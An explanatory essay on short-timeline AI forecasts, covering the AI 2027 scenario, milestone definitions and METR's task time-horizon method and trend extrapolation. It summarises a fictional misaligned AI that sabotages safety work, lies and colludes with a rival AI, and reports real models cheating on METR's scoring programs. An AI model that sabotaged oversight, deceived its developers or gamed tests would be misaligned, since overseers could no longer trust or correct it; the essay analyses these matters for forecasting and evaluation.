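# Scenario forecasts of AI agents within a few years: how they are built from benchmark trends, and how to judge them

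## What short-timeline scenarios predict and how they are put together

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of one possible future, which its authors present as likely or representative. Several such forecasts about AI agents have appeared since 2024. They share an outline in which, within a few years, agents take over software engineering and then AI research, after which AI improves far faster than human researchers could have managed.

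An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, without a person directing each one. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, a coding agent asked to fix a bug opens the relevant files, changes the code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Forecasters track agents' progress with benchmarks, which score different systems on the same fixed set of tasks. OSWorld, for example, tests basic computer tasks. The best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), predicted that agents would score 65% on OSWorld by the middle of 2025, up from 38% for OpenAI's agent Operator. A typical skilled non-expert scores about 70%.

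Many forecasters give a probability distribution over dates instead of a scenario. It assigns a chance to the event happening in each year, and some chance to it never happening. A distribution shows how unsure the forecaster is about the date, but not how the event comes about or what else is going on at the time. A scenario describes all of that but, taken alone, shows almost nothing about the uncertainty. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, the forecaster Eli Lifland described the trade-off he and his co-authors faced. Vague statements are more likely to be true, but it can be worth working out a specific hypothesis in detail even if it is unlikely.

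*AI 2027* combined a story with a set of probability distributions over dates, which Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) published in *Timelines Forecast* with the forecasting company FutureSearch. The distributions assume no large catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or the companies, and no serious disruption of supply chains. Anyone who thinks such events have a real chance of happening should expect later dates than the published ones.

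### The course of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the lead author. He wrote it with Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their draft in livelier prose. The story follows two invented companies, the American "OpenBrain" and its Chinese rival "DeepCent". OpenBrain's American competitors are three to nine months behind it.

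In 2025 the agents are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, though specialised coding agents begin to change how programmers work. OpenBrain concentrates on systems that can help with its own research. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 solves well-specified coding problems very quickly but fails at long, simple tasks. Late that year the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil.

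The plot depends mainly on what Kokotajlo and colleagues call the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much algorithmic progress (better training methods, as opposed to more computing power) in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it.

| Date in the story | System | What it can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Fast at short, well-specified coding tasks | 1.5 |
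| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Almost as good as top experts at research engineering | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Superhuman at coding | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | Does most of the company's research | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Better than any human at AI research | 50 |

These multipliers are much smaller than the increase in labour behind them. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which the authors equate to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed. The pace of progress only quadruples, because extra coding brings diminishing returns and other parts of research become the bottleneck. Computing power, which the authors think accounts for about half of all AI progress, keeps growing at its ordinary rate.

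Meanwhile Chinese spies steal Agent-2, and the race tightens. Agent-4 is misaligned: its goals differ from those the company tried to train into it, because training rewarded success at tasks far more than honesty. It sabotages safety work so that its successor will serve Agent-4 rather than the company, and researchers find signs of the sabotage. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the press. A joint committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using the system, and the story splits at this decision.

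In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which wins the trust of officials and, in 2028, runs a fast-growing robot economy. The American and Chinese AIs secretly make a deal without either government's knowledge, and in mid-2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Outside researchers join the project, catch Agent-4 in contradictory lies and shut it down. The company then builds weaker models whose reasoning people can read, and uses them to develop a superintelligence in April 2028 that appears to follow its instructions. War is avoided and most people become rich, while a very small group controls the AIs. The authors describe neither ending as a recommendation.

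The first half of AI 2027 has firmer support than the second. Its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 mostly extend straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 the story depends on AI speeding up its own development, where the authors had no comparable record to extend. During that year, AI goes from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. The authors called this pace roughly their median guess and said it could plausibly be about five times slower or faster, which means the events of that year could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

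Two earlier works supplied much of the pattern for these scenarios. Kokotajlo (2021), in *What 2026 looks like*, wrote an imagined history of 2022 and then built each year on the one before, ending in 2026, when AI assistants finally work for serious economic tasks. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, argued more directly from trend lines. He estimated that computing power and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, for a combined gain of about tenfold a year, and added the gains from turning chatbots into agents. On that basis he called human-level general AI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Automated researchers would then compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

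### Which event is being dated

"AI takes over AI research" could describe several different events, so forecasters have settled on a few milestones, each with a definition meant to be precise enough that the milestone can be given a date.

The earliest milestone in *AI 2027* is the superhuman coder: an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, while being much faster and cheaper. The same group, the AI Futures Project, has since moved to a different test, the Automated Coder (AC), which is met when the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The two milestones are similar, and the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the Automated Coder as "full automation of coding". Taken literally, though, the newer definition is easier to meet, because a company could prefer to keep the AI even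 if its best engineers were still better at some tasks.

Besides coding, research requires deciding which experiments are worth running and what the results mean, a skill that people in the field call research taste. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can do all of this. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as arriving roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is the broadest of the four. It is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including law, medicine and machine learning.

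The same set of beliefs gives a different date for each of these milestones. In *AI 2027*, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the superhuman researcher in August, and "artificial superintelligence", which is much better than the best human at every cognitive task, in December. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that SAR would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, while their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

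Even close colleagues disagree about how long it will take to get from one milestone to the next. With Kokotajlo's settings, the AI Futures Project's model takes one year to get from an Automated Coder to superintelligence. If only the rate at which AI improves at research taste is changed, to Lifland's lower figure, it takes a year and three quarters. Two people who agree on when coding will be automated could therefore still differ by nine months on when superintelligence will arrive.

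Definitions have a far larger effect outside this small group. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two events sound alike, and part of the 69-year gap seems to come from how people respond to the wording. According to Sarma and colleagues, the framing of a question can move estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays fixed. They also stress that much disagreement remains when the definitions match. Still, two forecasts for different milestones may not disagree at all, so it helps to check whether the milestones match before looking for a deeper reason.

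### The most likely year and the median year

The other common source of confusion is the title of *AI 2027*, which many readers took as the authors' central estimate.

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 48% thinly over later decades. The mode, or single most likely year, is 2027. The median, the date by which the cumulative chance reaches 50%, falls in 2029. The forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while giving the milestone only a 25% chance of arriving by the end of it. Forecasts of new technology often have this lopsided shape because the event cannot happen earlier than the present but can be delayed almost without limit.

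When *AI 2027* was published, its team considered 2027 the most likely single year (the mode) for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035, according to AI Futures Project's *Footnotes*. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's own median when they began writing. By publication that median had slipped to 2028, but they kept the scenario's timeline. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested treating it as an "80th percentile fast" scenario, which would mean about one chance in five that events move at least that quickly.

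All this was public from the first day, but the caveat about medians was in a footnote. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues moved it to the foreword "to prevent misunderstandings". The misunderstanding was predictable because the title names a single year. The caveat also matters for judging the forecast later, because if someone gives an event a one-in-five chance and it doesn't happen, that doesn't show they were wrong.

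Adding up the most likely duration of each step in a scenario can also give a total that is shorter than the most likely total. Suppose two steps must happen one after the other, each taking a year on average, with the same small chance of completion on every day until it is done. The most likely duration of either step alone is close to zero, because the first day is the most likely single day for it to finish, but the most likely total for both is a year. This does not affect the year in the title, since the authors chose 2027 as the most likely year for the milestone itself, but it is a reason to be wary of the spacing of events within any scenario written this way.

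### The chain of premises

The case for an early date in *AI 2027*, and in most forecasts like it, depends on five premises.

1. A benchmark tracks capability. The main measure here is the time horizon: the length of task, in terms of how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate. It comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. "Measuring how long a task an agent can complete" examines it.
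2. The trend continues. By METR's figures of early 2025, the time horizon for coding tasks had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since. Kokotajlo and colleagues supposed that the doublings would go on getting shorter, so that by March 2027 agents would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person years. "Extending the trend: doubling times, curve shapes and what could break them" tests this.
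3. A certain level suffices for the milestone. In the story, that March 2027 level is enough for a superhuman coder, though the authors professed "high uncertainty" about what the right level would be. "Setting the threshold: how long a task, and how reliably" takes up the question.
4. Test results carry over to real work. Benchmark tasks tend to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, and much of an engineer's job is nothing like that. The authors added estimates for the gap. "Checking benchmark results against real work" compares the two directly.
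5. AI then speeds up AI research. For each step from one milestone to the next, the authors estimated how long it would take with only humans working on the software, and then shortened the estimate to allow for AI's help. "Adding the speed-up from AI that helps to build AI" deals with this.

"Running the AI 2027 timelines model and finding its faults" shows how the model computes a distribution of dates from premises like these.

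An error about the trend or the threshold usually moves the date. If a superhuman coder needs a time horizon eight times longer than assumed, that takes three more doublings, which adds one year at four months per doubling or 21 months at seven. This is less than many sceptics would expect, and it is why disputes about the exact threshold matter less while growth stays exponential. It would be worse for the forecast if scores kept rising and the ability to do the job did not rise with them. Then the first or the fourth premise would be false, and further doublings could not be used to predict a date.

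The fifth premise affects the second, since AI that speeds up research also steepens the trend before any milestone is reached. Lately it has also become a starting point for forecasts. The biggest influence on the November 2026 forecasts of Lifland and colleagues was METR's estimate that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Someone who accepts that estimate has evidence for the fifth premise that does not depend on the first four, and so can expect an early date even while doubting the benchmarks.

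## Measuring how long a task an agent can complete

Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks that a system solves, which is awkward for forecasting. An agent that goes from 65% to 75% on OSWorld has improved, but the score gives little idea of how much closer it is to doing an engineer's job. Once every new agent scores 98%, the benchmark can't measure further progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), METR's original paper on the subject, proposed hours of human work as the unit instead. METR calls the resulting measure the time horizon and reports it for success rates of 50% and 80%.

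The case for using human time to measure a task's difficulty for a machine has to be empirical, because a computer can instantly multiply two numbers that would keep a person busy all afternoon. METR's announcement under the same title (2025) reported that the time human experts took on a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian, two Berkeley statisticians, reanalysed METR's public data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and also found a strong relationship for software tasks as a whole. The relationship is much weaker in some other areas. They cite METR's own follow-up work on video understanding and another group's work on a broad range of economically relevant tasks, where human time did little to predict which tasks an AI could complete. The measure is therefore well supported for software, but it should be checked before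 being applied to other work.

### From a set of tasks to a curve

METR begins with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that take a person anywhere from a few seconds to about 30 hours. Typical tasks include writing a function that meets a description and training a classifier (a program that sorts data into categories). Each task has written instructions and a scoring program that checks whether the result passes. Each must also be one coherent piece of work. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault, counts as a single long task.

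METR then times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. Each task usually gets about four attempts. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For 29% of the 228 tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

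METR then tests the agents. To work on a task, a language model needs a scaffold, which is a program that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. METR adjusts the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks, then runs the agent several times on each task in the main set. Its results page describes six runs per task, while a March note, METR (2026), gives eight as typical. Each run passes or fails, and reviewers check suspicious passes for cheating. The process takes at least a week or two.

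A published horizon describes a model together with a particular scaffold, and both the scaffold and the software around it can affect the result. When METR switched from its own testing software to Inspect, a system from the UK AI Security Institute, it ran several models on the same tasks with both. The horizon for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes, and the horizon for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes. These changes are well within the margin of error, and METR attributes little of the overall revision in its figures to the switch.

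The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% for the easiest tasks to near zero for the hardest. The predicted chance of success, P, is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from a one-hour task to a two-hour task has the same effect on the odds as going from eight hours to sixteen. METR chooses the h and β that best match the agent's passes and failures. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, since twenty variants of one problem are not twenty independent pieces of evidence.

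### The curve for GPT-5

For example, METR published both 50% and 80% horizons for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025. METR's results page lists the 50% horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes the same figure from METR's report on the model, along with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes.

Those two points determine the whole curve. At 80% the odds of success are four to one, so β(log₂ 137 − log₂ 25) must equal ln 4. The difference in logarithms is 2.454 and ln 4 is 1.386, so β is about 0.565. For an eight-hour task, t is 480 minutes and log₂ 137 − log₂ 480 is −1.81. Multiplying by β gives −1.02, which corresponds to a success probability P of 26%.

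| Human time for the task | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 16 hours | 17% |

Each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.57, which is a gradual decline. GPT-5 had a fair chance at some tasks that would take a person all day, but failed about a third of the time at tasks that would take a person an hour.

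The 137-minute estimate is imprecise, and METR's interval for it runs from 68 to 281 minutes. METR computes the interval by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and runs and refitting the curve. With β held at 0.565, the agent's chance of completing the eight-hour task is 17% at the low end of the interval and 39% at the high end.

The 80% horizon is even less reliable, as METR (2026) acknowledged in a note on the method's limitations. The curve has only two parameters, so its top and bottom cannot be fitted separately. If an agent starts to solve a few day-long tasks that it used to fail, and nothing else changes, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter, and its 80% point can move towards shorter tasks even though the agent has improved. METR wrote that a more flexible curve would be better and that it had kept the simple one partly because people can understand it.

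A 50% success rate at a given task length is also an average over tasks that an agent completes reliably, tasks it reliably fails, and tasks in between. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all passed or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. Retrying therefore helps less than the 50% figure suggests. Six independent attempts at 50% would produce at least one success 98% of the time, but with GPT-5's record on two-hour tasks, six attempts would do so about two thirds of the time at best.

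### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

An agent's two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent works by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a piece of code in one go where a person would build it up by trial and error.

The professionals METR hires to do its tasks are also new to the code, and METR compares them to new employees or freelance contractors. The tasks are self-contained so that the comparison between agents and humans is fair. Someone who has worked on a project for years may do in twenty minutes what takes a newcomer two hours, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

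An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do any job made up of eight-hour days. Most jobs involve other people and results that a program couldn't score, and Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that agents did worse on the messier tasks in their set. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so the same model could have a horizon of days in one kind of work and minutes in another. METR does not publish horizons for success rates such as 99%, which would take many more very short tasks to measure.

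### TH1, TH1.1 and the ceiling

METR has used three sets of tasks so far. TH1, from March 2025, had 170 tasks. TH1.1, which replaced it in January 2026, has 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, in most cases because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or an agent could easily cheat. It made the changes mainly to have more long tasks, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

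Changing the tasks changed the measured horizons of the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. With the same slope as before, GPT-5's estimated chance of completing an eight-hour task would now be about 34% instead of 26%. The intervals are wide enough that the old and new estimates are compatible, but a forecaster who takes one model's horizon from TH1 and a later model's from TH1.1 will mistake part of the revision for progress. The revision also made growth since 2023 look faster, as "Extending the trend: doubling times, curve shapes and what could break them" explains.

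Even the larger set soon proved too easy. To locate the point where an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs a good number of tasks that the agent fails. When it passes nearly everything, a handful of the hardest tasks determine the estimate, and one more pass or failure among them can move it by hours. The effect is visible in the intervals for TH1.1:

| Model | 50% horizon | Interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
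|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 12 |

For models up to Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the range was three or four times the lower end. For Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, it was twelve times. Although she works at METR, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she did not take the figure of 12 hours literally. She was still confident that the model had beaten her expectations. In January, her median guess for the best horizon at the end of the year had been 24 hours.

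In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, it noted there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with TH1.1. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do, but could not establish one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. METR still judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and, on a more open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success.

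Having too few tasks in the relevant range is also a problem well below the ceiling. The forum post *how to game the metr plot* pointed out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range where METR had only 14 tasks. METR had published each task's topic, so a company could raise its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without intending to. One reader replied that the case for exponential progress rests on six years of results and on similar trends in other datasets, which seems right to me for the long-term trend.

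 It is less help to someone who wants to know how good one particular model is.

METR responded to the ceiling with a new set of tasks, TH2. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the first results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that should take people far longer than any in the original set, and more open-ended ones, including tests of judgement on which the models did much worse. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is roughly 40 hours, far beyond the point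 where TH1.1 stopped giving reliable results.

### Errors in the human times

The higher ceiling makes it harder to measure how long people take, and Faisal also reported that most of the human times in TH2 are estimates. Paying several professionals to spend a week each on the same task is expensive, and some of them will fail. TH1.1 already had this problem, since METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

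Estimates of this kind can be badly wrong. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the contributor of one task points out that METR's data put the task's easy version at 18 hours and its hard version at 10. (HCAST is the collection that supplied many of METR's tasks.) Measured times are also biased, because METR averages only the successful attempts. Slower people tend to give up or run out of time, so the average reflects the faster ones. The contributor gives the example of one task that takes anywhere from one to ten hours and another that takes from one to a hundred. If some people finish both, the two tasks can end up with about the same official length.

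A reanalysis from 29 November 2026 estimated how much all this matters. METR's method treats each human time as exactly known. The LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, instead carried the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons, with these results:

- Including the uncertainty in the human times widens the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.
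- Taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28–47%.
- If the human times are all off in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons move by a factor of 2.3 either way.
- The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

If every human time is too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor too, so the rate of growth from one model to the next stays the same. An error of 2.3 times in the horizons equals 1.2 doublings. This shifts the forecast date for reaching a given horizon by about five months if horizons double every four months, or about eight months if they double every seven.

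An error that grows with the length of the task would not cancel out in this way. ErnestScribbler pointed out that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, and the public data could not rule this out. If so, the long tasks would look too short relative to the short ones, and the true growth in horizons would be faster than the published trend. Guesswork about week-long tasks could also distort the trend, in either direction. So the reanalysis is reassuring about the trend through TH1.1, but much less so about TH2, where most of the human times are estimates.

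Skilled people fail at some of the tasks too, which raises the question of whether 50% is the right standard. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposed measuring the longest task at which an agent is still more reliable than the people METR hired. That length doubled every 1.9 months, while the ordinary 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. Comparing agents with people is attractive in principle, but some of METR's participants failed because they gave up or ran out of time. An employee with a week to finish the job would not be in that position, so an agent could beat the participants' success rate on the longest tasks and still be less reliable than that employee.

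METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty, which may not hold even if those times are measured perfectly. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from the data. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI systems, while outside that range difficulty rises almost exactly as METR assumes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

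This mostly affects older models such as GPT-4o, whose horizons fell within the flat stretch. For some of them, the revised estimates lie outside METR's original confidence intervals. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted each model's underlying ability, a score with no reference to hours, and rescaled it, the points fell almost exactly on METR's. The chart may therefore be a good record of general progress at software tasks even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading. Nobody knows whether the relationship stays regular beyond the 30 hours or so that TH1.1 covered. Another flat stretch among week-long tasks could make horizons rise sharply with little real improvement, while a steep stretch would make real improvement look like stagnation.

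### When the agent cheats

The scoring program can also pass a run in which the model cheated. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment, or uses a method that the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as intended. It normally marks such runs as failures. This practice made little difference while cheating was rare, but it made a very large difference in June 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

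The model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours, when METR counted the cheating runs as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR also tried excluding those runs, which removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. This gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

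It is hard to say which way of counting is most accurate. Counting a cheated run as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success overstates that ability if the model cheated because it was stuck. METR could find out by fixing the task and running it again, though the model may find a new loophole. How often models cheat also seems to depend on how the instructions are worded, so changing a prompt could change the measured horizon even if the model's ability stays the same.

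The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. No other source of error in the method is nearly as large. METR ended up judging GPT-5.6 Sol mainly by other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and by the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That is a sensible way to assess a single model, but the conclusion is not evidence about whether the trend still holds, because METR assumed the trend in reaching it.

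## Extending the trend: doubling times, curve shapes and what could break them

A list of horizons becomes a forecast once someone draws a line through them and continues it. On an ordinary chart, growth by a constant factor looks like a curve that bends upwards ever more steeply. If the vertical axis shows the logarithm of the horizon, the same growth gives a straight line:

log₂ h = a + d / D

Here h is a model's 50% horizon, d is its release date counted in days, a is the height of the line on day zero, and D is the doubling time, the number of days the line takes to rise by one doubling. METR chooses a and D to keep the line as close as possible to the points. It includes only models that were at or near the frontier when they came out, because a weak model released late would pull the line down without adding information about the best systems.

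Nguyen and Fithian note that METR never uses release dates when it estimates a horizon, so the steady growth is an empirical finding, not a product of the measurement method. The slope of the trend line, however, depends heavily on which models the fit includes.

### How the choice of period changes the slope

On TH1.1, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November 2023 version 3.6 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes, about 6.5 doublings above either. Each doubling took about 151 days counting from March 2023 and about 116 days counting from November 2023. The two figures differ only because the first includes eight months in which the horizon hardly changed.

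A fitted line uses all the points instead of two, but the starting year still matters a great deal. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 announcement of the larger task set, gives these doubling times, with 95% intervals where METR calculated them:

| Models included | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
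| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling times for the trend since 2019 correspond to the "about seven months" in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, although 196 days is closer to six and a half months. METR did not rerun the oldest models on TH1.1, so the long trend in the right-hand column uses their TH1 horizons. Changing the tasks steepened the trend since 2023 because it lowered the earliest horizons and raised the latest.

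Fitting the trend to the longer period uses more models, but if growth did speed up around 2024, the fitted rate averages two different rates and matches neither. The shorter period includes only a handful of models, so a temporary burst could look like a lasting trend.

The 2026 results give a rough test. Extending the TH1.1 trends for a year from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours in November 2025 gives about 19 hours using the trend from 2019, 37 using the trend from 2023, and 91 using the trend from 2024. In November 2026 Faisal reported a working week, or 40 hours, which favours the middle estimate. The comparison is loose because METR had moved to the TH2 tasks by then and a factor of two is within the error for any one model. Cotra had based her January guess of 24 hours on the long-run trend, which implied slightly less than 20, and added only a little because she was unsure whether the faster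 recent growth was real.

Faisal, citing the news site The Information, also reported a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is within METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the trend from 2023, so it is not by itself evidence of further acceleration. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, a study of whether businesses will build software with agents instead of buying it, estimated 129 days from METR's data since 2023. This is close to METR's 131 days, but both estimates use the same tasks, so the agreement is a check on the arithmetic more than on the tasks.

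### From a working week to a working year

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times a 40-hour week. Since log₂ 50 is 5.64, an agent with a 40-hour horizon needs 5.64 more doublings to reach a year. Multiplying by the doubling time gives the wait, counted here from November 2026:

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | November 2026 estimate | 20 months | July 2028 |
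| 4.3 months | TH1.1, models from 2023 | 24 months | Late 2028 |
| 7 months | 2025 paper, models from 2019 | 40 months | Early 2030 |

Using the ends of METR's interval for the middle row, 107 and 161 days, the wait would be 20 to 30 months.

The forecast date depends less on the starting horizon than on the doubling time. If the true horizon were 20 or 80 hours instead of 40, the date would move by one doubling, or four to seven months. Switching from the fastest doubling time to the slowest moves it by more than a year and a half.

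The original paper, published in March 2025, projected that agents would reach a month of work, which METR counts as 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Getting there from 40 hours takes about two doublings. Agents would do so in mid-2027 at the current pace, and in early 2028 even at seven months per doubling, which is still before the earliest date in the original range.

These are dates for a 50% success rate on tasks like METR's, and nobody has timed a person on a 2,000-hour task. The record since early 2023 spans 9.4 doublings, from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to 40 hours, and the forecast adds more than half that number.

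### Why an exponential, and what it cannot rule out

Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but the horizon could also grow linearly, gaining the same number of minutes every year, or hyperbolically, with each doubling taking less time than the last until the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date. METR reports on its results page that it tried both alternatives on models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and that an exponential fitted much better. Hyperbolic growth is one kind of superexponential growth, which AI 2027 assumed might come later. "Running the AI 2027 timelines model and finding its faults" examines superexponential growth.

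Many people's first objection is that exponential growth always levels off. They have in mind a logistic curve, the S-shape that describes the spread of an epidemic: it rises exponentially, slows, and flattens out below a ceiling. METR rejects this fit because horizons have shown no sign of slowing, and adds that early data would not reveal the ceiling anyway. The algebra shows why. A logistic curve for the horizon is

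h = L / (1 + 2^((m − d)/D))

where L is the ceiling and m is the date on which the horizon reaches half of it. Long before m, the power of two in the denominator is so large that the 1 makes no difference, and the formula reduces to

h ≈ L × 2^((d − m)/D)

which is an ordinary exponential with doubling time D. If L doubles and m moves later by one doubling time, the two changes cancel and h stays the same. Early measurements therefore fit a low ceiling that is close in time about as well as a high ceiling that is far off. A small error in a few points can shift the best-fitting ceiling enormously.

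A logistic curve falls below the pure exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling that the horizon has already reached. With a horizon of 40 hours and a ceiling of 400, the shortfall today would be 10%, or a delay of about two weeks at the current pace. METR's interval for a single model typically spans a factor of four, so this shortfall would be undetectable, even though a 400-hour ceiling would keep agents from ever reaching a horizon of 2,000 hours.

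So the good exponential fit rules out very little beyond a ceiling just above the present horizon. Anyone who is sure that growth will continue needs to give a reason, as does anyone who expects it to stop, for example because a resource runs out.

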